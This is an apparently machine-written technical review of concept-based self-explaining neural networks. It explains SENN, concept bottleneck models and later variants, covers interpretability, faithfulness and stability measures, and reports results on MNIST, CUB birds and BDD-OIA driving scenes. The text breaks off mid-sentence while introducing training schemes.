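# Concept-based self-explaining neural networks on real-world tasks: interpretability, faithfulness and accuracy

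## What a self-explaining network is and what is asked of it

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, by passing numbers through many layers of weights learned from examples. People can rarely interpret the numbers in the middle layers, so when a driving network outputs "stop", they cannot tell whether a red light, a pedestrian or a quirk of the training pictures caused it.

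Concept-based self-explaining networks try to remove this difficulty by design. Such a network first turns the input into a short list of properties, called concepts, such as "red light" or "yellow belly", and then computes its answer from that list. Each concept has a value that represents how strongly the property is present. These values and the weights the network gives them are the explanation.

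### Explanations built in and explanations added afterwards

The older approach is to train an ordinary network and explain it later. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes post-hoc methods, which run a separate explainer on a finished network, from self-interpretable networks, which produce the explanation and prediction together. A post-hoc explainer may highlight the pixels that mattered most, or it may be a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a known concept in the network's activations.

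Koh, Nguyen and colleagues argued in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) that probes leave two problems unsolved. If a probe finds "narrow joint space" inside a network that grades knee X-rays, that doesn't show whether the grade depends on the concept, and there is no clear way to edit the network's internal numbers to change it alone. The probes were also less accurate on bird photographs, getting about 9% of the concept labels wrong, against about 3% for networks trained to predict the concepts.

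In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) showed a different weakness of post-hoc explanations. When they added faint noise to a picture of a digit, the predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the explanations changed considerably.

An explanation built into a network is not necessarily a good one. Ji and colleagues point out that even when a network has a separate structure for showing contributions, that structure can reflect accidental correlations.

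### The common parts

Let x be the input. A first block of layers turns it into intermediate features h(x), a long list of numbers without names. Designers usually borrow this block from a network already trained on a large image collection. A concept encoder turns the features into k concept values, c₁(x) to cₖ(x), often between 0 and 1. A label predictor turns the concept values into the answer y. In the simplest case the label predictor is a weighted sum, and the weight on each concept is its relevance score θ:

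f(x) = θ₁(x)c₁(x) + θ₂(x)c₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)cₖ(x)

*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) uses this form for a network that mixes labelled and unlabelled concepts. In SENN, the self-explaining neural network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, extra layers compute new relevance scores for every input, so a pedestrian can count for more at a crossing than on a pavement. A typical concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh and colleagues named, has weights that stay fixed after training.

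When there are several possible answers, each concept needs a weight for each answer. A person could read the 84 weights that link 21 driving concepts to four actions, but 112 bird concepts and 200 species require 22,400. Some label predictors don't have a single weight for each concept and answer. Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network for knee X-rays, so a user has to change a concept's value and see how the grade changes.

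Fixed weights let the input affect the answer only through the concept values, but weights that vary with the input, θ(x), let it affect the answer through the weights as well. At the extreme, a network could set a single concept to 1 for every picture and compute the answer entirely through θ(x), which would make it an ordinary black box whose concept explains nothing. To address this, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added a training penalty that keeps the relevance scores steady across similar inputs.

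### Where the concepts come from

SENN learns its concepts along with the task, using only inputs and answers. It needs no concept labels, which are annotations that record whether a concept is present in a training example. Someone then has to name each of these unsupervised concepts by looking at the examples that activate it most.

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the designers name the concepts in advance and train the encoder to predict each one. The training labels come from people or, more cheaply, from another model, in which case they are called surrogate labels.

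Another approach is to start with a trained network, search its activations for recurring patterns, name the patterns and compute the answer from them. The search often uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's activations with a few active units from a large learned set.

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs, divides methods mainly by whether they fix the meanings first and then learn to detect them, or detect patterns first and then assign meanings. Fixing the meanings first requires labels. The bird dataset described below has 312 for each of its 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million yes-or-no judgements. Assigning meanings afterwards saves that labour but doesn't guarantee that any human word fits what the network found. More than 80% of the surveyed papers deal only with images, so most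 of the evidence on either approach is about images.

### A worked example

Take a driving network that has to decide whether "stop" is the right action, and suppose it uses three concepts.

| Concept | Value | Relevance to "stop" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| Clear road | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 |
| Pedestrian | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Score | | | 1.85 |

If a logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability, a score of 1.85 gives about 86% for "stop". Setting the relevance of "red light" to zero removes that concept from the sum. The score drops to 0.05 and the probability to about 51%, so the decision depended almost entirely on the light.

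An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with the correct one and recomputes the answer. Suppose a passenger notices that the red glow came from a shop sign and that the road ahead is clear. "Red light" becomes 0 and "clear road" becomes 1, so the score becomes 0 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −1.3 and the probability of "stop" falls to about 21%. Even if the relevance scores vary with the input, the intervention doesn't change them, because the network computes them from the picture rather than the concepts.

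Removal and intervention are easy to confuse because they give the same result when the correct value is zero. Removing "pedestrian" from the original sum gives 1.65, whereas correcting its value to 1, for a pedestrian the network almost failed to detect, gives 2.65. Koh and colleagues add that an intervention changes the network's estimate of the world, not the world itself. Correcting the value for "swelling" can therefore improve the predicted arthritis grade even if swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it.

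### What "interpretable" can mean

Interpretability covers several properties, and a network can have some without the others. One is that people should be able to understand the network's concepts, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call explicitness. They present each learned concept as a grid of the training images that activate it most. One grid of digits seemed to be about diagonal strokes, mostly from sevens, though whether a grid has a theme is partly a matter of opinion.

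Concept faithfulness is the degree to which a concept's value tracks the property it is named for. A concept can be understandable and still fail to track that property. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) defines faithfulness by the expected error between predicted and true concepts on the task's own data. It distinguishes this from accuracy on the final label, which even meaningless random concepts can support.

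*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving network that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Training rewards only correct actions, so the network can learn a "red light" concept that also activates for pedestrians and still stop whenever it should. This confusion can cause errors when the rule changes, for instance to let a vehicle proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road.

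Relevance faithfulness is about whether the relevance scores, which are the weights in the sum, match the effect of removing each concept. The worked example shows that they can fail to match even in a weighted sum. "Clear road" has a higher relevance score (1.5) than "pedestrian" (1.0), but removing "pedestrian" shifts the sum by 0.20, while removing "clear road" shifts it by 0.15. A display of relevance scores alone would mislead here, so it needs to include the concept values too or, better, the product of each concept's value and relevance score.

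Explanations should be stable, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure the worst case, which is the largest ratio, among inputs x′ close to x, of the change in relevance scores, ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖, to the change in concept values, ‖c(x) − c(x′)‖. If two nearly identical street frames get relevance scores of 2.0 and 0.3 for "red light", the explanation is of little use even when the network chooses the right action for both.

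Finally, an intervention that truly corrects a concept should improve the answer. This depends on concept faithfulness. Suppose the numbers in the table come from the earlier network, whose "red light" concept also fires for pedestrians, and describe a street with a pedestrian in the road and no traffic light. When a user correctly sets "red light" to 0, the score drops from 1.85 to 0.05, and the prediction goes from a confident, correct "stop" to close to 50/50.

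Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, explain why correcting a concept value can fail to improve the label prediction. The label predictor learned what concept values mean from the network's own values, and a human's corrected values do not carry the same meaning. Koh and colleagues observed this effect in one of their X-ray models, which was trained with nearly all the weight on predicting the final grade. Giving it the true concepts slightly increased its error.

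A further requirement is concept completeness, which means that the concepts together contain everything in the input that bears on the label. Knab and colleagues state this as conditional independence of the label y from the input x given the concepts c. The three concepts in the table are incomplete because none of them can represent a stop sign.

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) turned the condition into a score. The score subtracts the accuracy of random guessing from both the best accuracy achievable using the concepts alone and the full network's accuracy, then divides the first result by the second. A score of 1 means that the concepts alone are enough to match the full network's accuracy.

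Their example shows that completeness can fail abruptly when a single concept is missing. The label indicates whether an odd number of m independent coin flips came up heads. All m flips together give a completeness score of 1. Without any one of them, the score falls to 0 because the rest predict no better than chance, even though each remaining flip is as relevant as before. A list of individually important concepts may therefore explain very little.

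### From digits to birds and roads

SENN's first image tests used MNIST (handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs, 32×32 pixels). It reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST and 78.56% on CIFAR-10, roughly the same as ordinary networks of its size. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola left larger images to future work.

Input size matters a good deal for SENN because its stability penalty needs the derivative of every concept with respect to every input number. A digit image has 784 numbers, so 30 concepts require about 24,000 derivatives. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) gives a frame size of 720 × 1280 pixels for the driving dataset described below. With colour, each frame has about 2.8 million numbers, so 30 concepts require about 83 million derivatives. Koh and colleagues could not run SENN on bird photographs because it took too much memory, and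 Sawada and Nakamura had to change its design before they could run it on birds or driving scenes.

Digits are also too easy for reasons unrelated to memory. A small network solves them almost perfectly, so adding a concept layer barely reduces accuracy. Concept errors are easy to spot because each image holds one familiar symbol. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, describe a network that learns to add two digits from only the pairs (0, 6) and (2, 8). It can read the first pair as (3, 3) and the second as (5, 5) and still get both sums right. In a crowded street scene, such errors can be checked only if someone has labelled the concepts.

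Much of the work on harder images therefore relies on two labelled datasets. The first is CUB-200-2011, which Wah, Branson and colleagues presented in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011). It has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, most of them roughly 500 pixels on a side. Paid online workers marked 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as belly colour, and the positions of 15 body parts. Some of the species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers.

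Most concept research uses a reduced version with 112 attributes. Because the workers' labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species. For example, if more than half the crow pictures are labeled as having black wings, every crow picture gets that label. They then removed attributes present in fewer than 10 species, as *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) reports.

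The vote removed noise, but it also gave all pictures of a species the same labels, whatever each picture shows. A network can therefore score perfectly on the concepts by recognising the species and outputting its labels. Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels agree with the original per-image labels in only about 82% of cases. They also trained classifiers to predict species from the true per-image labels alone, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy.

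Ordinary image networks in Koh and colleagues' tests reached about 83%. With chance at 0.5%, the completeness formula gives a score of roughly 0.45 for those two figures. This estimate is crude because annotation errors lower it, but it suggests that the 112 attributes leave out much of what distinguishes the species. A CBM with high accuracy on CUB must get some information from elsewhere. A smaller problem is that the test photographs may, as Caltech warns, overlap with ImageNet, the image collection used to train many of the borrowed feature layers.

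The second dataset, BDD-OIA, consists of driving scenes. In *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) chose 22,924 five-second clips with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles, because they considered most driving footage too simple to require a decision. Annotators marked four actions (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and 21 explanations, which later work treats as concepts. Researchers normally use the last frame of each clip as the image, as *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) still does.

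These labels record only reasons for actions, so a pedestrian on the pavement who gives the driver no cause to stop is not labelled. For the two turns, the explanations are mostly reasons why the turn is impossible. The counts are very uneven, with "traffic light is green" occurring 7,805 times and "no lane on the left" 150 times.

A frame may also allow several actions at once, such as moving forward and slowing down. However, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) adds a rule to the dataset that stopping excludes moving forward. Two studies on BDD-OIA may therefore involve somewhat different tasks.

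The network that Xu and colleagues built for the dataset predicts actions and explanations in parallel from the same features. It is not self-explaining in the sense used here, because deleting "red light" from its output would leave the action unchanged. Sawada and Nakamura placed the 21 explanations between the image and the action, so changing one can change the action.

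## The view that concepts can be learned from the task alone

Linear regression is easy to interpret but often too simple for tasks such as image recognition, while deep networks can handle those tasks but are hard to interpret. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set out to show that this apparent conflict between interpretability and performance is a "false dichotomy". They planned to generalise linear regression in steps until it had the capacity of a deep network, while keeping the properties that make a linear model interpretable.

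On this view, experts would ideally supply the concepts, as when doctors judge a tumour by how irregular or elongated it looks. If they haven't, the network can learn its concepts from the inputs and the correct answers.

### From linear regression to a self-explaining network

A linear regression computes f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why people can interpret it. Each input xᵢ is something observable, such as a measurement. Each coefficient θᵢ gives the size and direction of that input's effect. Because the effects add up, a reader can consider one input at a time.

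The first generalisation lets the coefficients depend on the input, so that f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx. A deep network computes the coefficients θ(x), and the model multiplies each one by the matching entry of x and adds up the results. This model is nearly as powerful as any deep network but, without further limits, no easier to interpret.

For example, the function f(x) = x² fits the formula exactly if θ(x) = x. At x = 3 the coefficient is 3, but raising x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.61, rather than the 0.3 expected from a linear model with that coefficient. θ(x) works as a coefficient only if it changes slowly enough that the model behaves like a linear one around each input.

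The next step is to replace raw inputs with concepts, because people don't think about pictures pixel by pixel. The model becomes f(x) = θ(x)ᵀc(x). The concepts c(x) could be totals over parts of the input, filters designed by experts, distances to typical examples, or something the network learns.

The final step replaces the sum with a more general function g. In the resulting definition, a self-explaining model has the form f(x) = g(θ₁(x)c₁(x), …, θₖ(x)cₖ(x)) and meets five conditions:

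- g is monotone and additively separable, so the effect of one concept's contribution does not depend on the others.
- Increasing any contribution θᵢ(x)cᵢ(x) never lowers the output.
- The relevance scores are stable relative to the concepts. Around every input x₀ there is a neighbourhood, and a constant L, for which ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖c(x) − c(x₀)‖.
- Each cᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
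- The number of concepts, k, is small.

SENN uses a plain sum for g, which automatically satisfies the first two conditions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave the last two to the designer, because the right concepts and how many to use depend on the application. They give a mathematical way to enforce only the stability condition, so the definition requires interpretable concepts without providing a way to check for them.

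### The stability penalty

Suppose for a moment that the relevance scores were constants. The input could then affect the output only through the concepts, and the chain rule of calculus would give

∇ₓf = ∇_c f · J

Here ∇ₓf lists how fast the output changes with each input number, and ∇_c f lists how fast it changes with each concept. J, the Jacobian of the concepts, lists how fast each concept changes with each input number. In a linear model ∇_c f is simply the list of coefficients, and θ(x) should play that role near any given input. Because this is hard to enforce directly, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola put θ(x) in place of ∇_c f and penalise the network for any mismatch between the two sides:

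L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

The product rule gives another way to read this penalty. When f(x) is the sum of the terms θᵢ(x)cᵢ(x), its gradient has one part that comes from changes in the concepts, θ(x)ᵀJ(x), and another that comes from changes in the relevance scores. Subtracting the concepts' part leaves

L_θ = ‖c₁(x)∇ₓθ₁(x) + … + cₖ(x)∇ₓθₖ(x)‖

The penalty is zero if the relevance scores are constant around x, and it generally grows as they change faster. For the function x², with θ(x) = x and c(x) = x, the penalty is 3 at x = 3.

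The formula no longer depends on how fast the concepts change. A network could also produce x² with the concept c(x) = x² and a constant relevance score of 1, and the penalty would be zero. All the complexity would then be in the concept, which the reader has to interpret. At the extreme, a network could learn a single concept that equals the answer and give it a relevance score of 1.

### How SENN learns concepts without labels

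To rule out such empty concepts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask for three properties. Fidelity means the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input. Diversity means a few non-overlapping concepts can represent any input. Grounding means people can immediately understand each concept.

For fidelity, SENN has a decoder, a network that tries to redraw the input from the concept values alone. A concept that merely encoded "seven" would do badly here, because the decoder could not tell a slanted seven from an upright one. The complete training objective is

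L_y + λL_θ + ξL_c

where L_y is the error on the labels, L_c is the error of the redrawn input, and λ and ξ set how much the two extra terms count. For diversity, the network is trained towards sparsity, which means that most concept values are close to zero for any one input.

The training objective has no term for grounding, which depends on people naming each concept after training from the images that activate it most. These names don't affect what the network learned. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also considered generating artificial images that each activate only one concept, but left this for future work.

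### What the first tests found

Relevance faithfulness is easy to test in SENN because a concept can be removed by setting one coefficient to zero, whereas removing part of an image for an ordinary network requires painting something else in its place. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed each concept in turn, recorded how much the probability of the predicted answer fell, and correlated these drops with the relevance scores. They did this for learned concepts on MNIST and for raw inputs on several small tabular datasets, where they also compared SENN with the post-hoc explainers LIME and SHAP.

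Since the score is a sum, removing concept i changes it by exactly θᵢ(x)cᵢ(x). Much of the agreement therefore follows from the model's additive form, and the test cannot show whether a "diagonal stroke" concept responds to diagonal strokes.

SENN did much better than every post-hoc method on its authors' worst-case measure of stability. The search for the worst nearby input was more thorough for SENN because it could follow gradients, whereas it was limited to 40 tries per input for LIME and 200 for the other methods. A more thorough search finds worse cases, so the unequal effort cannot explain SENN's lead.

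One test used COMPAS, a dataset about the risk scores that US courts use to predict reoffending. Training with the penalty made the explanations more consistent for two people who differed only in whether the data recorded them as African American.

The penalty did not reduce accuracy much. On MNIST, SENN reached 99.11% without it and 98.7% at the strongest setting. On some other data, a moderate penalty improved accuracy, probably by discouraging the network from fitting quirks of the training examples. On COMPAS, SENN reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression.

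These results support learned concepts less than they seem to. The COMPAS network used the raw inputs as its concepts, so its advantage over logistic regression came from letting the weights vary with the input. Only the two image datasets involved learned concepts, and one of them, MNIST, is very easy.

On CIFAR-10 the learned concepts mostly captured dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. They were sometimes informative. For example, when the network mistook a deer for a ship, the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer".

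SENN fell behind an ordinary classifier in accuracy when later researchers used a stronger network. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, built SENN on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and measured 84.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, up from 78.56% in the original tests. A classifier that used the same kind of network but did not have to pass its answer through concepts reached 91.68%, so this comparison did not show that SENN can be interpretable without losing accuracy.

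Another difficulty is that the model relies mainly on the network that produces the relevance scores, θ(x), for its capacity, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola intended. For CIFAR-10, that network had five convolutional layers followed by further layers, while the concept encoder had two convolutional layers. A reader can see the relevance scores but not why the network produced them.

### Steady weights, unsteady concepts

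The penalty appears to have a weakness, because its formula doesn't limit how fast the concepts change. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) confirmed this experimentally in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST and looked for small changes to an image that would alter the explanation but not the answer.

In one example, an altered 9 still looked like a 9, and the network still classified it correctly, but its concept values were close to those of a 2. The relevance scores barely changed. Zheng and colleagues had expected the scores to respond as if the image were a 2 and could not explain why they didn't.

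The answer can stay the same after such a change because many combinations of concept values give the same weighted sum. With relevance scores of 2 and 1, for example, the concept values (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1. The explanations differ, though, because the sum comes entirely from the first concept in one case and entirely from the second in the other.

The problem was common across the test set. Normally, an image's concept values are much closer to those of another image of the same digit than to those of any image of a different digit. After the alterations, the distance to the nearest image of a different digit was typically smaller than the distance between an unaltered image and its nearest match of the same digit.

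The original stability measure cannot detect this. It divides the change in relevance scores by the change in concept values, so a large change in the concepts lowers the ratio and makes the explanation seem more stable. Zheng and colleagues also tested PrototypeDL, a network that compares each image with learned typical examples and gives them constant weights. Its ratio is therefore always zero, a perfect score. Yet they altered an image of a 2 so that it most resembled the network's typical 0, while the network still classified it as a 2.

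These are worst cases that the researchers searched for, and ordinary noise may have a much smaller effect. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had also used worst-case searches to test post-hoc explainers, so it is fair to judge SENN the same way.

Zheng and colleagues proposed two remedies for others to explore. One is to train the concept encoder on altered images of this kind as well. The other is to require the concepts to be stable too, so that near any input x₀, ‖c(x) − c(x₀)‖ ≤ L′‖x − x₀‖ for some constant L′. SENN already limits changes in the relevance scores to at most L times the change in the concepts. Limiting changes in the concepts relative to the input would therefore constrain the whole explanation, and the relevance scores would change by at most L × L′ times the change in the input.

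### Whether anyone can name the concepts

Even a stable concept is of little use if nobody can tell what it represents. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) compared the five concepts of a SENN trained on MNIST with four that people might use to describe digits: loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature. One concept matched vertical lines, with a correlation of 0.71, and two others matched horizontal lines and loops. The remaining two matched none of the four, though they might match a property not on the list.

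Gandini and Genoni were more critical of SENN in *Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME*, a 2024–2025 course project at the University of Trento. They built on code from a 2020 University of Amsterdam replication by Elbaghdadi, Hussain and colleagues, which also introduced DiSENN, a variant meant to keep the concepts separate. Gandini and Genoni's SENN classified 98.9% of MNIST digits correctly but, judging mostly by eye, they found that it "fails to provide meaningful explanations". They preferred two post-hoc methods, LIME and Integrated Gradients. A student project on one dataset is not conclusive, but it is a reminder that high accuracy is no evidence of meaningful concepts.

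*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a project report on another variant, traces the problem to the decoder. To redraw a digit, the decoder needs its slant and line thickness, so the concepts have to store details that are irrelevant to which digit it is. Also, nothing forces the concepts to be separate. If someone changes the concept values slightly, the redrawn picture may no longer look like a digit.

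The VaeSENN variant replaces this setup with variational autoencoders. These encode each image as a distribution over possible values instead of a single point, and training pulls the distributions towards a standard one whose dimensions are independent. This makes neighbouring values more likely to represent similar images.

VaeSENN separates a digit's "style", such as its rotation, from its concepts in two stages. The first autoencoder receives the correct label and learns only the style. The second receives the style and learns the concepts, so the concepts no longer need to store the style.

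On MNIST and CIFAR-10, VaeSENN was about as accurate as SENN, and the pictures it redrew from slightly altered concept values looked better. Its concepts were not clearly more separate than SENN's, and the report concluded that a SENN alone "will most likely not do the job".

### Making it run on birds and streets

Like the stability penalty, SENN's decoder needs more memory as images get larger, because it has to produce every pixel. To fit bird photographs and driving scenes on a 32-gigabyte graphics processor, Sawada and Nakamura built a modified SENN (M-SENN), which replaces the decoder and applies the penalty where it takes less memory.

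In place of the decoder they used a discriminator, a small network d that judges whether two things belong together. It receives the concept values of an image x along with intermediate features, either from the same image or from a different image x′. Training minimises

(d(c(x), h(x)) − 1)² + d(c(x), h(x′))²

so the discriminator should output 1 for matching pairs and 0 for mismatched ones. The concept encoder trains at the same time, and it can help only by putting information into c(x) that identifies the image. This is a weaker demand than the decoder's. The concepts have to hold enough to tell images apart, which is less than it takes to redraw them.

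To make the penalty cheaper, Sawada and Nakamura had the concepts and the relevance scores start from the same intermediate features h(x). By the chain rule, both gradients in the penalty then include the same factor, the change of h(x) with x. Leaving out that factor gives

‖∇ₕf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

where Jₕ lists how fast each concept changes with each feature. The new Jacobian is 0.014 times the size of the old one on CUB and 0.00074 times on BDD-OIA. With 2,048 features per driving frame, 30 concepts need about 61,000 derivatives instead of 83 million. The sharing and the discriminator together also cut the number of network parameters to about 40% of what a simple combination of SENN and a CBM would need.

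The new penalty keeps the relevance scores steady when the features change slightly, but the scores can still change sharply if a tiny change in the pixels causes a large change in the features.

On CUB, the modified SENN had a species error rate of 19.1%, against 19.9% for a CBM, though it used 256 concepts and the CBM used 112. It did worse than the CBM on BDD-OIA, with a mean F1 score of 0.539 for the four actions, against 0.610. (An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a network's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.) The CBM may have done better because it also learned from the 21 labelled reasons, while the modified SENN formed its concepts from the four yes-or-no actions alone.

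Sarkar and colleagues reported results for SENN on large images, which suggests that the obstacle was computational rather than fundamental. Their ResNet-18 version reached 58.55% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 58.81% on an older, smaller collection of bird photographs. Training SENN on CIFAR-10 took 11.3 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 4.2 seconds for a CBM.

They also set all the strongly active concepts to zero and measured how many answers were still correct. On a dataset of 50 animal classes, SENN's accuracy fell from 76.41% to 61.39%, while a CBM's fell from 81.61% to 40.29%. SENN's answers thus depended less on its strongly active concepts than the CBM's did. SENN may have also used its weaker concepts, or the relevance scores, which are computed from the whole image, may have passed on information about the answer that bypassed the concepts.

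### Mixing named and unnamed concepts

Sawada and Nakamura proposed the modified SENN for use in a hybrid model, CBM-AUC (a concept bottleneck model with additional unsupervised concepts). They reasoned that people decide partly on grounds they can state and partly on know-how they cannot put into words, and they wanted a network with both. CBM-AUC learns some concepts from labels and others without them, and its relevance scores vary with the input.

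The network keeps the free concepts sparse by retaining only the largest values and setting the rest to zero. On CUB, it retained half of the values.

| Network | CUB: species error | BDD-OIA: mean F1 for actions | BDD-OIA: mean F1 for named concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.199 | 0.610 | 0.292 |
| Modified SENN | 0.191 | 0.539 | 0.098 |
| Hybrid (CBM-AUC) | 0.177 | 0.658 | 0.342 |

The hybrid did best on every measure. The CUB version had 112 named and 144 unnamed concepts, but the error had already fallen to 0.183 with only 16 unnamed ones. The unnamed concepts may not explain all of the improvement, because the hybrid also differs from a standard CBM in having varying relevance scores. The hybrid also predicted the named concepts better than the CBM did. Sawada and Nakamura think the extra capacity allowed the network to keep other information out of the named concepts.

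Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether a network can discover human concepts by itself. They replaced randomly chosen named concepts in the CUB network with unnamed ones, keeping the total at 112. The hybrid's error in classifying species barely changed, while the error of a CBM that lost the same concepts rose sharply.

But the hybrid's concepts as a whole matched the human attributes less and less, much as the CBM's did. If the unnamed concepts had rediscovered the missing attributes, the match would not have declined this way. The network evidently learned other information that was just as useful for telling species apart.

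Heat maps show the image regions behind each concept. On driving scenes, the maps for "traffic light is red" and "obstacle: car" covered sensible areas, but one unnamed concept responded to traffic signs, signals and the cars ahead at once. Sawada and Nakamura describe such concepts as tangled sets of things that people would consider separate, and they regard separating these things without labels as an open problem.

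The quality of the concepts also depended heavily on the pretrained layers that produce h(x). For driving, Sawada and Nakamura used an object detector already tuned to street scenes. When they replaced it with Inception-v3, a general image classifier, the hybrid's F1 score for actions fell from 0.658 to 0.485 and its score for named concepts fell from 0.342 to 0.16. The heat maps no longer matched the concepts' names. The concepts a network learns "from the task alone" therefore depend a good deal on what its early layers had already learned.

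### Later versions

Most later versions of SENN give up part of the original design, though *C-SENN* (2022) keeps it and adds a contrastive loss. Sarkar and colleagues removed the network that computes θ(x). In their version, an ordinary classifier gives the answer, while a separate branch learns concepts and is trained to predict the same answer from them. The ordinary classifier reached 91.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

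Predictions made from the concepts alone were 90.86% accurate, still well above SENN's accuracy. They matched the network's answers on 99% of CIFAR-10 images but only 90% of ImageNet images. This design is not self-explaining in the strict sense, because the concepts do not produce the network's answer.

*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) keeps the answer dependent on the concepts but makes the relevance scores constant. Each score is +α, 0 or −α, with the same α throughout, so a concept counts for a class, against it or not at all. On average, five of the 50 concepts have a nonzero score for each class. Because constant scores are perfectly stable, the network does not need the computationally intensive penalty.

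The method starts with an ordinary trained network and selects 50 of its features. A fitting procedure then finds weights that link these features to the classes. The method keeps the largest weights, five per class on average, and replaces their sizes with the average size. It then fixes these weights and trains the rest of the network further so that the features adapt to them. This cycle repeats several times.

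Norrenbrock and colleagues expect this to produce more general concepts. With 200 bird species and 50 features, each feature is used for about 20 species on average. Its weight is the same size for all of them, so a stronger activation cannot single out one species.

Q-SENN's accuracy is much closer to an ordinary network's than SENN's was. With ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, Q-SENN reached 85.9% on CUB and 74.3% on ImageNet, while the unrestricted version reached 86.7% and 76.1%. On bird pictures whose backgrounds matched the species in training but not in testing, Q-SENN reached 67.3% and the unrestricted version 39.4%.

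The evidence that the learned features are meaningful to people is less direct. Q-SENN's features matched the human attributes in CUB about twice as well as the ordinary network's did, but less well than the features of a CBM trained on those attributes. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that measuring interpretability for people requires experiments with people. Constant weights also do not answer Zheng and colleagues' objection, since small changes to the image could still alter the concepts.

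*QPM* (2025) assigns exactly five features to each class, choosing the features and the assignment by discrete optimisation, and it also works on ImageNet. *CHiQPM* (2025) lets the network answer with a set of classes when it is unsure. The set contains all classes that share the most important features with the most likely class, so an uncertain prediction might be "one of the black birds". Conformal prediction, a statistical method, adjusts the set's size so that it includes the right answer at a chosen rate.

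*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025) keeps the original varying relevance scores but does not learn the concepts. It uses a SENN to decide which base stations a phone should connect to. The 13 inputs are numbers that engineers already understand, such as signal strength and the load on each station, and they serve directly as the concepts. Nowosadko and colleagues consider it an advantage to have no learned concept encoder, because explanations of learned concepts are often dubious.

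In a simulation with three phones and three base stations, the SENN averaged a reward of 1.805, about the same as an ordinary deep network's 1.803 and well above the 1.428 of the best rule of thumb in use. Rewards fell as the researchers strengthened the stability penalty. SENN matched or beat the alternatives on data whose inputs already had names, as it did in the 2018 COMPAS test.

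## The view that concepts should be named in advance

The inputs to the COMPAS and mobile-phone networks already had names. Pixels have no useful names, so the designers of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) list the concepts before training.

Koh and colleagues argue for this view with the example of a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with a network's help. She might ask whether the network gave a severe grade because the joint space looked too narrow. She might also notice that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, correct that value and watch the grade change. She can do both because the list of concepts uses her own terms. She can also review the list before anyone trains a network, whereas with SENN checking can start only after training. The concept labels make it possible to measure how often each value is right.

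Koh and colleagues also tested whether SENN would learn the clinical features radiologists use without being trained on them. They trained a SENN with ten concepts on knee X-rays, then fitted linear probes to predict ten clinical features from its concept values. The average error was 0.68 standard deviations, the same as for an ordinary network, while CBMs trained on those features had an error of about 0.53. SENN's concept values may have held other information that was just as useful for grading, but radiologists had no terms for it.

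### Three ways to train the network

In 2009, systems for recognising faces and animals predicted attributes before giving an answer, but networks trained directly from pixels to answers soon outperformed them. Koh and colleagues revived the idea in 2020. They took an ordinary image network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and added a loss that compares each unit's value with the concept label.

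Let c* stand for the concept labels of a training example, c(x) for the encoder's values and q for the label predictor. L_c is the error on the concepts, summed over all of them, and L_y is the error on the final label. The two parts can learn in three ways:

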